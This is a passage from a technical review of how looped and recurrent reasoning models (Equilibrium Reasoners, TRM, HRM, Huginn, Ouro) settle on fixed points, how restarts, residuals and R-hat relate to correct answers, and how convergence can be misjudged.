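The path-dependent maze network solved most mazes from its usual start but none from the worst start, so its ordinary accuracy didn't show how much it relied on the usual start. The comparison with the path-independent network is somewhat uneven, because the path-dependent network ran for at most 12 steps, the number at which it was most accurate, while the path-independent one could run for up to 500 and had far longer to recover from a bad start.

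*Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (2026) runs each model from the usual start and from five random ones, which differ in direction and range in size from 0.001 to 1,000. It measures the gap between states separately from the gap between predictions, which is useful when different states decode to the same answer. But its plots show only the median and the middle half of the six runs, so they would not show a single run that ended somewhere else.

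### Agreement and correct answers

Across networks that differed in depth, learning rate and method of finding the fixed point, Anil and colleagues found that higher alignment scores went with higher accuracy, provided the loops ran long enough. To find out whether path independence was the cause, they retrained 12 prefix-sum networks in three ways:

- starting half the examples in each batch from random noise instead of zeros;
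- varying the number of steps at random;
- adding a penalty whenever runs from different starts ended in similar states.

The first two changes raised both alignment and accuracy, and the penalty lowered both. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, but each change could also have affected accuracy in some other way. Random starts, for example, expose the network to more varied states during training.

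A low score, like a high R-hat, may just mean that the loop stopped too early. Half of the networks trained with random starts used as few as six steps in training. When tested with so few steps, they had low scores and made many mistakes. With many more steps, they solved every problem of the length they had trained on and nearly all the 64-bit ones.

Alignment also tracked correctness on individual problems. Anil and colleagues scored 300 strings at each of five lengths, using the 12 networks trained with random starts, and found that right answers mostly had high scores and wrong answers low ones. They suggest using the score to check predictions when the correct answers are unknown. However, the low scores almost always came from runs whose states diverged instead of settling. The residual is large in such runs, so a monitor could have detected them without restarts. The experiment therefore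 provides little evidence about wrong answers from runs that look settled.

On the maze task, many loops ended in a cycle instead of a fixed point but still gave the correct path. The state moved by only about 0.5% to 1.5% of its length at each step, depending on the size of the maze, which would count as converged under the 2% rule of Huang, Shi and colleagues. A large cycle, like the one in which 9/z jumps between 1 and 9, would not count as converged under that rule.

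### Equilibrium Reasoners

The Equilibrium Reasoners of Huang and colleagues use restarts to get better answers as well as to study the loop. They build on the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a puzzle solver in which one small network repeatedly updates two hidden vectors. TRM always starts from the same state. Huang and colleagues draw the start at random for every run, and they replace the plain update with

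z(k+1) = z(k) + (1 − λ)(f(z(k); x) − z(k)) + βε(k),

where λ is the damping, β sets the amount of noise, and ε(k) is a fresh vector of standard normal noise. With their settings of λ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the state moves 95% of the way to where the plain update would put it, and each coordinate gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Damping does not move the fixed points, because the middle term is zero wherever f(z; x) = z.

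Random starts expose the network to more of the state space during training. They also penalise it for giving different answers to the same puzzle from different starts. The noise is meant to keep runs from getting trapped early in a poor attractor.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved completely. Each step is a full round of updates, equivalent to 42 layers for Sudoku and 15 for mazes.

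| Model | Steps | Runs per puzzle | Sudoku | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM baseline | 16 | 1 | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| With random starts | 16 | 1 | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| With random starts and noise (Equilibrium Reasoner) | 16 | 1 | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, longer run | 64 | 1 | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, longer run with restarts | 64 | 128 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

The new training made a large difference on mazes and a small one on Sudoku. Restarts helped more on Sudoku, where they cut the error rate from 7% to 0.2%. On mazes, they cut it only from about 11% to 7%.

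To choose one answer from the 128 runs per puzzle, Huang and colleagues average each run's residual over its last three steps and take the answer from the run with the lowest average. On Sudoku, restarts begin to help only after about four steps. Before that, the runs have not had time to settle into different attractors.

Part of the gain comes from extra computation, because 128 runs of 64 steps total 8,192 steps. On a random sample of 2,048 of the Sudoku puzzles, a single run of 1,024 steps solved 96.1%, and 128 runs of 64 steps solved 97.9% with eight times as many steps. The 97.9% is also well below the 99.8% reported for the full set.

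Huang and colleagues measured path independence as the gap between one run's accuracy on a puzzle and the mean accuracy of 128 runs, averaged over puzzles. Training with random starts and noise reduced it from 28.6 to 1.3 percentage points on mazes and from 3.6 to 0.1 on Sudoku. The Sudoku figure is questionable, because a puzzle that half the runs solve should contribute a gap of 50 points. An average of 0.1 would mean that nearly every Sudoku is solved by all the runs or by none, so restarts could improve accuracy very little. Huang and colleagues measured the gap at 16 steps and the benefit of restarts at 64, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. The measure also treats a puzzle that every run gets wrong as perfectly path independent.

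### Choosing the most settled run

The alternative to picking the run with the lowest residual is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. The two rules can differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose 10% of starts converge to a wrong attractor and the rest to the right one, and runs at the wrong one have the smaller residual. A single run is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote among 32 runs is almost always right. The lowest-residual rule is right only if all 32 runs miss the wrong attractor, which has a probability of 0.9³², or about 3%, and adding restarts lowers that probability further.

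If the right attractor is the one that is reached from 10% of starts and that has the smaller residual, the results are reversed. The majority vote almost always fails, while the lowest-residual rule succeeds about 97% of the time because only one run has to reach that attractor.

Huang and colleagues compared selecting the lowest-residual run with taking a majority vote on Sudoku, using the TRM baseline, TRM with random starts, and the full Equilibrium Reasoner. In the baseline, the lowest-residual run could do worse than the majority vote. With random starts, and especially with noise as well, selecting by residual reached a given accuracy with fewer runs than the vote and had a higher maximum accuracy. Since the selection rule was the same in all three models, its success depended on how training had shaped the attractors. Relying on small residuals to monitor a model would therefore require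 evidence about that particular model.

Their appendix sets out when a small residual does imply a right answer. Suppose the state z is in the basin of a fixed point z*, and within that basin each update shrinks distances by at least a factor L, which is below 1. The distance from z to z* is at most the distance from z to f(z; x), which is the residual, plus the distance from f(z; x) to z*. That last distance is at most L times the distance from z to z*. Rearranging gives

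‖z − z*‖ ≤ residual / (1 − L).

With L = 0.5, a residual of 0.01 means the state is within 0.02 of the fixed point. With L = 0.99, the same residual allows a distance of up to 1, so a slow loop can have a small residual while it is still far from the fixed point.

Suppose the fixed point z* decodes to the right answer, and at the least certain position in the puzzle the right label scores higher than the next-best label by a margin γ. If that margin changes by at most G per unit of distance, the decoded answer is right whenever the residual is below (1 − L)γ/G. The argument assumes that z* is right and does not establish it. Near a wrong fixed point, the same inequality guarantees a wrong answer.

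*Invariant-Measure Reasoners* tested the released Equilibrium Reasoners with single runs. It classified a run as fixed if the residual, the relative change in its answer-bearing vector, stayed below 5% for the last 64 updates. Every fixed run on Sudoku and 98.5% of those on mazes gave a right answer, so a low residual was an excellent sign of correctness for these models. The runs that were not fixed made up 4.1% of Sudoku runs and 14.7% of maze runs, and most of their answers kept changing.

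The 5% rule would have worked poorly for another set of models in the same study. These had nearly the same design but took their answer from the average output over the whole run, much as a statistician averages a sampler's draws. In the version whose hidden state had no extra padding positions, about half the runs were not fixed, though the share varied widely between training runs. More than 97% of those moving runs gave a stable, correct answer. A monitor using the 5% rule would have flagged about half of all runs, nearly all of them wrongly.

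### Four attractor patterns

Huang and colleagues attribute these results to the attractors available for each puzzle. They ran 512 random starts over 256 Sudoku puzzles, projected the paths onto two dimensions and marked which states decoded to the right answer. They describe four patterns, each of which predicts whether more steps or more restarts will help. The last column of the table is an inference about what a comparison between runs would find.

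| Attractors for the puzzle | Effect of more steps | Effect of more restarts | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that decodes to the right answer | No help | No help | Possible, but on a wrong answer |
| Right and wrong ones together | Help only for a run already in the right basin | The most useful remedy | Runs split into groups |
| A right one with a narrow or weak basin | Help runs that are only weakly drawn to it | A better chance of entering the basin | Few runs reach the right answer |
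| A right one with a broad, stable basin | Steady improvement | Little to add | Almost complete |

When right and wrong attractors coexist, R-hat or the convergence graph could reveal the split. But if no attractor is right and every run ends at the same wrong answer, the runs agree as well as they do in a broad, correct basin, and restarting the loop from any number of points can't distinguish the two cases.

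### The same method on other puzzles

*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* trained and tested Equilibrium Reasoners on six kinds of puzzle, using the released code. It scored each method both with a checker, which gives credit if any of the method's candidate answers is valid, and without one, when the method has to choose an answer by its own rule. The difference between the two scores shows how often a method finds a valid answer but chooses an invalid one.

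The study did the same for the method in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), which adds noise to a trained TRM, runs it many times in parallel and picks the run with the highest halting score. That score comes from a small part of the network trained to predict whether the current answer is right.

| Puzzle | Equilibrium Reasoner, with checker | Without | Probabilistic TRM, with checker | Without |
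|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Maze-Hard | 95.0% | 87.4% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| Light-Up | 91.4% | 80.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Nurikabe | 77.1% | 57.7% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| Tapa | 26.7% | 17.4% | 76.4% | 74.9% |
| Heyawake | 31.6% | 18.8% | 88.7% | 88.7% |

When the Equilibrium Reasoner selected its own answer, it lost no accuracy on Sudoku but lost 8 to 19 points on the other five puzzles, so the close link between settling and being right did not carry over to them. Its training also worked badly on Tapa and Heyawake, where an ordinary TRM solved 73% and 86% with a single run. This may be partly because the settings were chosen for Sudoku and mazes.

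The halting score never lowered results by more than 1.5 points. Its task was easier because, outside Sudoku, the noisy runs rarely found solutions that a single TRM run had missed. Unlike the residual, the halting score also needs known answers during training.

Other methods use simpler signals to choose an answer. *C-voting* (2026) runs a recurrent model from several random starting points and selects the run whose answer the model is most confident in. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that Dillon reached 97% on Sudoku-Extreme by taking the answer from the ensemble member that halted first.

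Restarts also need to begin from different initial states. *Input-Conditioned Search* took Sudoku puzzles on which TRM had failed and added random noise to the failed end state. None of these runs recovered at any noise size. Substantially more recovered when the noise was added to the initial state. In a related test, delaying the noise by only two steps sharply reduced the chance of recovery. If a finished loop returns to the same state after a small perturbation, this shows that the attractor is stable, but not whether other attractors exist.

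### R-hat itself

As with language models, no published study appears to have computed R-hat on the latent states of these puzzle solvers. The closest use of a sampler statistic on latent reasoning is in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (2026), which runs a recursive model with 16 parallel copies of its state, called particles, and sets a threshold on their effective sample size. In particle methods, this number usually measures how evenly weight is spread across the particles, and it does not test whether the loop has converged. It is 16 if all the particles count equally and 1 if one has all the weight, and a low value triggers a fresh selection of particles.

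Equilibrium Reasoners would suit a direct test because they already use random starts and noisy updates. For each puzzle, an experimenter could run the model 128 times, using eight starting points with 16 noise sequences each, and compute nested R-hat from the final states. If the starting point no longer mattered, the result would be about √(1 + 1/16), or 1.03. The experimenter could then check whether the model tends to fail on puzzles with higher values.

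Because the noise is small, the statistic would react to differences between end states that are too slight to change the answer. It would also have to improve on a measure that is much easier to compute, the share of runs that give the same answer.

### Small networks and single answers

The evidence comes from very small models. The Sudoku network has about 5 million parameters and the maze network about 264,000, by the count in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, while Huginn has 3.5 billion. Huang and colleagues made the maze network small on purpose, because larger ones solved nearly every maze and left no room to compare methods. *Input-Conditioned Search* likewise reports that three ordinary TRMs solved between 99.8% and 100% of the same mazes without restarts. The maze results therefore show what restarts can do for a deliberately weakened network. Running a large language model 128 times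 for each answer would also take a lot of compute.

It also mattered that each puzzle had a single right answer. In an earlier maze dataset, most mazes had several shortest paths, but the training data marked only one as correct. Models trained on it did not improve with extra steps, and random starts and noise made their results worse overall. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which penalised a network for settling on a valid path other than the marked one. They built a new dataset in which every maze has one shortest path. Most questions people ask a language model are like the earlier mazes, because two runs can reach different answers and both be right.

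For continuous-thought models, forgetting the starting state may not be desirable. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) tested latent reasoning models on pairs of problems about routes through a graph, with some connections changed between the two. Partway through one problem, it replaced the latent state with the state from the other, kept the original question in place, and let the model finish. In one of the three designs tested, the results suggested that the latent states carry out a step-by-step search, so a transplanted state can change the answer to that of the other problem. A loop scores better on Asymptotic Alignment when it discards a state from another problem, but in a model of this kind, discarding it could mean that the latent steps did not contribute to the answer.

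## Controlled experiments: loops that settle on wrong answers

Restarts show whether runs end in the same place, but not how a run reaches a wrong answer. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) followed individual runs of the hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), a puzzle solver that preceded the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). HRM always starts from the same hidden state. It applies the same block of computation, called a segment, up to 16 times, receiving the puzzle each time. Within a segment, a fast hidden vector updates four times and a slow one twice. Only the slow vector carries over to the next segment, so a monitor would track it. An output network can decode the slow vector into a full grid after any segment, and a halting unit can end the run early.

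HRM learned from 1,000 very hard Sudokus and rearranged copies of them, and it solves 55.0% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. Its average error over many puzzles falls smoothly from segment to segment, but single puzzles look quite different. Ren and Liu plotted runs in two dimensions and sorted them by eye into four types.

| Type of run | What the state does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few segments and stays there | Right |
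| Non-trivial success | Lingers around one point for many segments, then jumps to the solution | Right |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Converges to a fixed point | Wrong |

### What a test would read on the plateau

In a non-trivial success, the error drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then falls to zero almost at once. A one-number loop shows how convergence tests could respond to such a plateau. Suppose each update adds z² + 0.01 to z until z reaches 1, the right answer, where it stays. A run that starts at −0.5 slows down near 0, moving by less than 0.02 in each of 15 consecutive updates, and then goes from 0.28 to 1 in four updates. A second run, started at −0.6, is 0.001 away from the first after ten updates. An observer who stopped there would see a small residual and close agreement between runs, although both are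 still far from the answer.

Split R-hat would flag the first run. It is about 2.3 when computed on the two halves of the states from the fifth update to the twelfth, because the state is still rising slowly. But a healthy loop that closes a tenth of the remaining distance to its fixed point at every update also scores about 2.3 on any eight successive states, so a high R-hat doesn't distinguish a plateau from slow but ordinary settling.

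HRM provides even less usable data. It has a single starting point, so repeated runs are identical and comparing them gives no information. Its 16 segments are also too few for most of the tests.

### Two rival attractors

For one puzzle of this type, Ren and Liu started the loop from many points on a plane through the latent space. Two points attracted the state, one decoding to the right grid and the other to a wrong grid, with a clear boundary between their regions. The model solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started nearer the right point, but when it started nearer the wrong point, it stayed there for a large and variable number of segments, or permanently. HRM's usual start led to the wrong point first. As in the missed-basin calculation, several starts on that side of the boundary could agree on the wrong grid.

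Strictly speaking, a deterministic run that eventually leaves a point was never in that point's basin. In the runs that escape, the misleading point may be a place where updates nearly vanish, like 0 in the one-number loop, rather than a true attractor. More steps help a run leave such a place, but never a true attractor. The two cases could look the same during the plateau.

Ren and Liu also counted the repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes of the decoded grids. The wrong point was a shallow local minimum of this count. Between the wrong point and the right one, the number of conflicts rises slightly and then falls to zero. They think it is too early to say that HRM minimises conflicts, but the pattern would explain why the state gets stuck.

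A monitor could count constraint violations, because this requires no answer key. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) reports that a newer looped solver still settles on a stable but wrong grid for a few Sudokus, and suggests using constraint violations to select restarts. The count must also include any changes to the digits printed in the puzzle. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* shows a settled grid that had no repeated digits but was wrong because the model had changed a printed digit.

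### Solving a puzzle and then spoiling it

HRM can also reach the right answer and then lose it. On the hard test puzzles, its output stayed the same once it was right. But when Ren and Liu gave it completed Sudokus with a single row or cell left blank, it held its answer steady on only about 75% of them. In one example, the grid was right after the first two segments, and later updates introduced errors. Sometimes HRM never produced the right grid, even with one cell to fill, because nothing in its design forces it to copy the given digits.

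*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) distinguishes between the loop at which an answer is first correct and the loop from which it stays correct. On nearly complete puzzles, HRM often finds the correct answer very early but may never settle on it.

Ren and Liu attribute the fault to training. HRM's designers saved computation by calculating each weight adjustment from one segment at a time. They justified this shortcut by assuming that the state stops changing once the answer is right, but the training does not ensure this. Since the training puzzles were all very hard, nearly solved states appeared only late in training, when the network's own segments began to produce them.

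Adding an easier copy of every training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, eliminated the failures on simple puzzles and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. A modest gain makes sense because the hard test puzzles had not shown this fault. On Maze-Hard, a set of 30 × 30 mazes, instability was the main cause of failure and wrong attractors were rare. A monitor designed around HRM's Sudoku failures could therefore miss most of its maze failures.

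### Spreading the starts by changing the puzzle

Ren and Liu tried to free HRM from wrong attractors by adding random noise to its state. The noise sometimes led to a solution but usually disrupted the state, and they found no reliable way to make it work. Two indirect methods did better. In one, they relabelled the digits, for example by swapping all the 3s and 7s, had HRM solve the result, which it treats as a new puzzle, and translated the answer back. In the other, they ran the same puzzle on ten checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points in training. The final answer was the majority vote among the runs that halted in time.

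| Method | Original training | With easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

These results complicate the advice to start R-hat's chains far apart. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random start may be a state that the network never learned to handle. Equilibrium Reasoners can handle random starts because they were trained with them, whereas HRM had always started from the same state. Relabelling the puzzle varies the runs without putting the network in an unfamiliar state. However, R-hat assumes that all chains follow the same update rule, and a relabelled puzzle or a different checkpoint changes that rule, so only the decoded answers are easy to compare.

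An experiment in *Input-Conditioned Search* suggests a way around this. It took 239 Sudokus on which TRM had settled on a wrong answer and rearranged each one in eight ways, for example by swapping rows. It then undid the rearrangement in the hidden state so the states were comparable. Runs on the rearranged puzzles reached the right answer at some point in 35.4% of attempts, compared with 5.9% for reruns of the original puzzles. When only the first update used the rearranged puzzle and later updates used the original, the rate was still 34.6%.

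One update on a rearranged puzzle can therefore give a run a useful new starting point, after which every run follows the same rule. This could spread the starting points for R-hat better than random noise does, though the study did not compute R-hat. On mazes, rearranging the puzzle for a single update was less effective (60.5%) than keeping it rearranged throughout (72.4%).

### Wrong answers that survive noise

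Those 239 puzzles came from a larger set of 4,320 that one TRM checkpoint failed to solve even after a very large number of updates. In 4,073 of these failures (94%), the state was still moving irregularly, so a monitor that flagged every moving run would have caught them. In another 5.5%, the state had settled.

The same monitor would do badly on mazes. In three standard TRM models trained on Maze-Hard, only 0.6% to 5.6% of apparent errors were still changing after the usual 16 steps. Some of the apparent errors were valid paths that differed from the one in the answer key. When *Input-Conditioned Search* retrained the model on the same mazes with a randomly chosen shortest path as each target, the share still changing rose to 53.3%, and accuracy fell to 53.1%. So how often wrong answers settle depends partly on how the training labels were chosen.

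In the restart experiments, adding noise to a failed end state never led TRM to a right answer. For the 239 settled Sudokus, the study also tracked the state for 64 updates after adding noise, which ranged from about a thousandth of the state vector's length to its full length. Every run kept its wrong answer, but the state returned to where it had been in only 75% of runs with the smallest noise and 6.8% with the largest. Neither the spread of the states nor the agreement on the answer would show that the answer was wrong.

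Right answers can also come from states that keep moving. In a run on Light-Up, a puzzle about placing lamps, the state cycled with a period of three and changed by 29% of its length at each update, but the answer was right. In a run on Heyawake, a shading puzzle, the state changed by only 1.8% per update and the answer was wrong. No cutoff on the residual would classify both runs correctly.

### Proofs that a wrong attractor can vanish

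Input-conditioned search, which the study is named after, changes the puzzle when a run fails. It writes a tentative digit into an empty cell and restarts the model from its usual state. It uses the model's own scores to choose which digits to try and which answer to return. If this fails, it tries rearranged versions of the puzzle. Without a checker, it solved 99.7% of Sudoku-Extreme and 99.1% of Maze-Hard, compared with 98.8% and 91.8% for the next-best methods.

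Changing the input can help because it changes the update rule, and the new rule may not have the wrong attractor. The plateau loop shows this if we replace 0.01 with a number a, so that each update adds z² + a. With a = −0.01, the loop has two fixed points, one at −0.1 that attracts nearby states and one at 0.1 that repels them. As a rises, the two points move toward each other. They merge at a = 0 and disappear when a is positive, a change mathematicians call a fold.

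*Input-Conditioned Search* proves that such folds occur in trained networks. It used six small models that solve 4 × 4 Sudokus, with states of 256 or 512 numbers. For each test, it blended the numerical encoding of a puzzle, e(x), with the encoding of the same puzzle plus one extra digit, e(x′):

e = (1 − λ)e(x) + λe(x′).

It then followed a wrong fixed point as λ rose from 0 towards 1. It detected 57 folds among 376 combinations of model, puzzle and extra digit.

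For 51 of them it completed a computer-assisted proof, called a certificate, with strict bounds on rounding error. Each certificate shows that an exact merging point exists, that one of the two merging fixed points attracts nearby states, and that every state in the neighbourhood decodes to a wrong answer. Trained networks can therefore have true attractors that decode to wrong answers, at least for these blended inputs.

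Losing one wrong attractor does not guarantee a right answer. The loop was restarted from the old wrong state with λ just past the fold in 51 cases. In the 42 cases where the added digit was correct, 31 runs ended at the right answer, and most of the others moved to a different wrong one. In the nine cases where the digit was incorrect, one run ended at the right answer.

The certificates apply to selected cases in very small models, and each covers only the neighbourhood of its merging point. Other wrong attractors may remain at λ = 1, when the extra digit is fully in place. In a full-size Sudoku model, the study tracked one wrong fixed point through two folds to another attractor with the same wrong answer, which persisted to λ = 1. The study calculated this numerically and did not prove it.

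The restart also matters. For the 239 settled failures, adding a correct digit and restarting gave the right answer in 73.9% of attempts, while adding the same digit and continuing from the settled state never did.

### Training against wrong fixed points

A loop built to find fixed points can still settle on wrong answers. *Input-Conditioned Search* used Maze-Hard to test the Attractor Models from *Solve the Loop*, which stop iterating when the residual is small. The models had a valid path among their candidates for 80.7% of mazes but returned one for only 53.6%.

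Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Reasoning Models*, trained a network specifically to correct its own wrong fixed points. The network receives a puzzle c and a noisy version x of the solution grid, and predicts probabilities for the symbol in each cell. It then takes its latest prediction s as an additional input:

s(k+1) = D(x; c, s(k)),

where D is the network and x stays fixed while the loop runs. The full solver can also reduce the noise in x between updates. Unlike HRM's hidden vector, s is readable as a grid at every step.

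In ordinary training, the network was trained on predictions it had made in a single pass from a noisy copy of the right answer. When solving a puzzle, it instead received predictions it had already revised many times, which could be wrong with high confidence. As the loop continued, successive predictions became more alike while the probability the network gave to the right digits fell. The remedy, Fixed-Point Forcing, runs the network's own loop during training and teaches it to recover the right answer from whatever the loop produces. The table gives the average share of puzzles solved over three training runs. Zebra puzzles ask who lives in which house, given a list of clues.

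| Version | Sudoku-Extreme | Zebra | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 13.1% | 62.3% | 77.6% |
| Feedback, ordinary training | 32.6% | 36.9% | 96.2% |
| Feedback with Fixed-Point Forcing | 99.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |

Fixed-Point Forcing starts from a network that has already completed ordinary training, so part of the gain may come from training for longer.

The method also changed how well convergence indicated a correct answer. Helbling and colleagues tested how well the residual, the difference between successive predictions, separated right answers from wrong ones on Sudoku-Extreme. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a smaller residual than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC was 0.50 after ordinary training, no better than chance, and 1.00 after Fixed-Point Forcing. Similarly, whether selecting the lowest-residual run worked for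 Equilibrium Reasoners depended on their training.

The score of 1.00 may be based on few failures, because a model that solves 99.2% of a 1,000-puzzle test set gets only about eight wrong by the end. Helbling and colleagues caution that convergence is "not a formal certificate of correctness".

### From puzzles to language

Looped language models also turn right answers into wrong ones. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, decoded the state after every loop in eight models and compared each prediction with the actual next token of the prompt. For 3% to 11% of tokens, depending on the model, an earlier loop predicted the token correctly and the last loop did not. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small model tuned for reasoning, later loops changed 9.1% of predictions from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right. These figures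 measure how well a model predicts text, which is a weaker test than solving a problem.

On actual questions, many answer changes don't affect correctness. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) compared Huginn's answers at an early loop with its final answers on 128 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Later loops corrected 24 answers, made seven correct answers wrong, and replaced 30 wrong answers with other wrong ones, so a change of answer was a poor sign of progress.

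States also settle on wrong predictions. Olszowiec and colleagues found that 98% to 100% of tokens settled in Huginn and the other two models that receive the prompt again at every loop. Settling here means that the last steps were less than a quarter as large as the first. Yet on maths prompts, Huginn's final prediction matched the next token only 62% of the time, so roughly a third of its tokens must have settled on something else. Many of those predictions may have been reasonable continuations, unlike a wrong digit in a Sudoku.

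Training affects stability in language models too. Huang, Shi and colleagues trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, which rises as a model's text predictions get worse, increased by more than 25% when training had calculated weight updates through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had used only the last two. Such shortcuts don't guarantee stability, because HRM was trained with a one-segment version and still spoiled easy puzzles.

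The lesson about random starts partly carries over. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. In the three models that reread the prompt, noise 50 times as large as the state did not noticeably change how often answers were broken or refused. In the five that receive the prompt only at the start, noise four times as large as the state led to broken or unrelated text. HRM rereads its puzzle at every segment but still handled random noise badly. All three robust language models had also trained from random starts, so that training may matter as much as the rereading.

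Other methods depend on features that only puzzles have. A program can count the conflicts in a Sudoku, and relabelling its digits doesn't change the problem. An open-ended question usually has no such count, and rewording it may change its meaning. Fixed-Point Forcing needs a known right answer for every training example, and Helbling and colleagues leave less structured tasks to future work.

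## Observation of trained looped language models

Most of what researchers know about settling in language models comes from recording hidden states while a trained model processes ordinary text. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 loops on a user's question, treated the last state as an approximate limit, and plotted each token's distance from it at every earlier loop. Tokens approached the limit at very different speeds, and the slowest were in "really wronged", the key phrase in the question. Three identical single-dot tokens also behaved differently from one another, so the speed depends on context as well as on the token. Huang, Shi and colleagues found only a weak rank correlation (0.14) between a token's position in the text and the number of loops it needs.

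Geiping and colleagues also projected the states onto the six directions in which they varied most. The states of many tokens moved to a point and stayed there. Others, such as those of the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette, went into an orbit. A few, including those of "wrong", drifted steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues suggest the model could use such a drift to count its loops, but they did not test this.

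These plots show selected tokens. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* measures how common each pattern is by classifying every token in the GSM8K test set over 128 loops. Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not reach a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues had made their orbit plots with a long system prompt that tells the model to be a careful and deliberate assistant, and with that prompt the share rose to 0.14%. Padding of the same length gave 0.05%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. The share of problems with at least one token that did not reach a fixed point was 0.76% without a system prompt and 2.81% with the long one.

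The exact percentages depend on the study's thresholds, which were chosen by eye. A token counted as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state in at least 90% of the loops. That allows an angle of about 18 degrees between the two states, so a small orbit would also count as a fixed point.

Huginn also appears to be largely path independent. When Geiping and colleagues restarted it from several random states, the same tokens converged, orbited or drifted along similar paths. They showed this with plots of a few tokens but did not compute a summary measure such as the Asymptotic Alignment score.

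### A cycle inside a settled loop

*A Mechanistic Analysis* compared four looped language models on 256 GSM8K problems. It gave the models each problem with its written solution and recorded the state after every layer. The two models new to this report are Retrofitted Llama, an ordinary language model that researchers converted into a looped one, and Parcae, a looped model designed for stability.

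| Model | Loops in training | Input enters at every loop | Behaviour over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 32 on average | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Parcae (770 million parameters) | 8 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Ouro (1.4 billion parameters) | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

In the three models that settle, each layer's output converges to its own fixed value. Suppose a loop has two layers, where the first halves the state and the second adds 3. The whole loop turns z into z/2 + 3 and has a fixed point at 6. There, the first layer always outputs 3 and the second always outputs 6. The study calls this a cyclic fixed point and proves that it follows whenever the state at the end of the loop stops changing, because each layer then receives the same input on every pass and so gives the same output.

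An observer who recorded every layer in order would see 3, 6, 3, 6 and might conclude that the loop was cycling. To avoid this mistake, any test has to compare states from the same layer in different loops.

The study also proves that the change in a layer's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others, is at most a constant times the change in the layer's input. Once the states change slowly, the attention patterns must therefore change slowly too, so each layer in the settled models keeps doing nearly the same thing in every loop.

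The distance from the 128th state is zero at loop 128 whether or not the model has settled, so the useful evidence is how early the distance becomes small. For the drifting loop z + 0.01, half the initial distance remains at loop 64, whereas for (z + 1)/2 almost nothing remains after 20 loops.

### How a drifting state can look settled

Small steps between successive states are not enough to show that a loop has converged. In Ouro, the steps shrink to a low level, yet the state doesn't reach a fixed point. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... behaves the same way. Its hundredth step adds 0.01 and brings the total to about 5.2, an increase of about 0.2%. The 2% rule of Huang, Shi and colleagues would count the sum as converged, but it grows without limit.

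Cosine similarity can be even more misleading. *A Mechanistic Analysis* built randomly initialised 12-layer models with different arrangements of normalisation, which rescales a state to a standard size. In one arrangement, the model normalised the input to each layer but not the state carried between layers, and the original input did not re-enter the loop. The state's cosine similarity to the 128th state became very high even though the state grew longer at every loop.

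Cosine similarity between successive states can approach 1 because the state is growing longer, even when the updates are not getting smaller. If a state of length 1 changes by 1 at a right angle, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0.71. If the state has length 100, the same change gives 0.99995. Relative step size also shrinks as the state grows, even if the updates stay the same size. Plotting the state's length alongside its direction shows when this is happening.

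Feeding the input back in at every loop made most of the random models stable, and leaving it out made all of them unstable. Models with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation were unstable even with the input, so Ouro's drift may come from its design as well as its training.

A simplified loop explains the effect of re-entry. Suppose each loop multiplies the old state by ρ and adds 1. The total approaches 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1.33 for ρ = 0.25 and 4 for ρ = 0.75. At ρ = 1, old contributions never fade and the total grows forever. In a real model, a matrix replaces ρ, and the size of its largest eigenvalue, the spectral radius, must be below 1 for the total to converge. The study measured a spectral radius of 0.48 for Retrofitted Llama and 0.24 for Huginn, although the simplified analysis does not strictly apply to Huginn, which normalises its state inside the loop.

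To test this directly, the study trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a single fixed number, ρ, controlled the carry-over. Training used eight loops on average and at most 16, and the tests used up to 128. With ρ = 0.25, the state kept a steady size and perplexity stayed constant beyond the trained range, whereas with ρ = 1 the state kept growing and perplexity rose.

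The full-size models fit this pattern. Earlier evaluations the study cites found that Ouro gets worse beyond its four trained loops, while Huginn's scores stay level or improve. Within four loops, however, Ouro's attention patterns are about as regular as those of the stable models. Its instability is mainly a problem in longer runs, which a convergence test might require to collect enough states.

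### Rules for stopping

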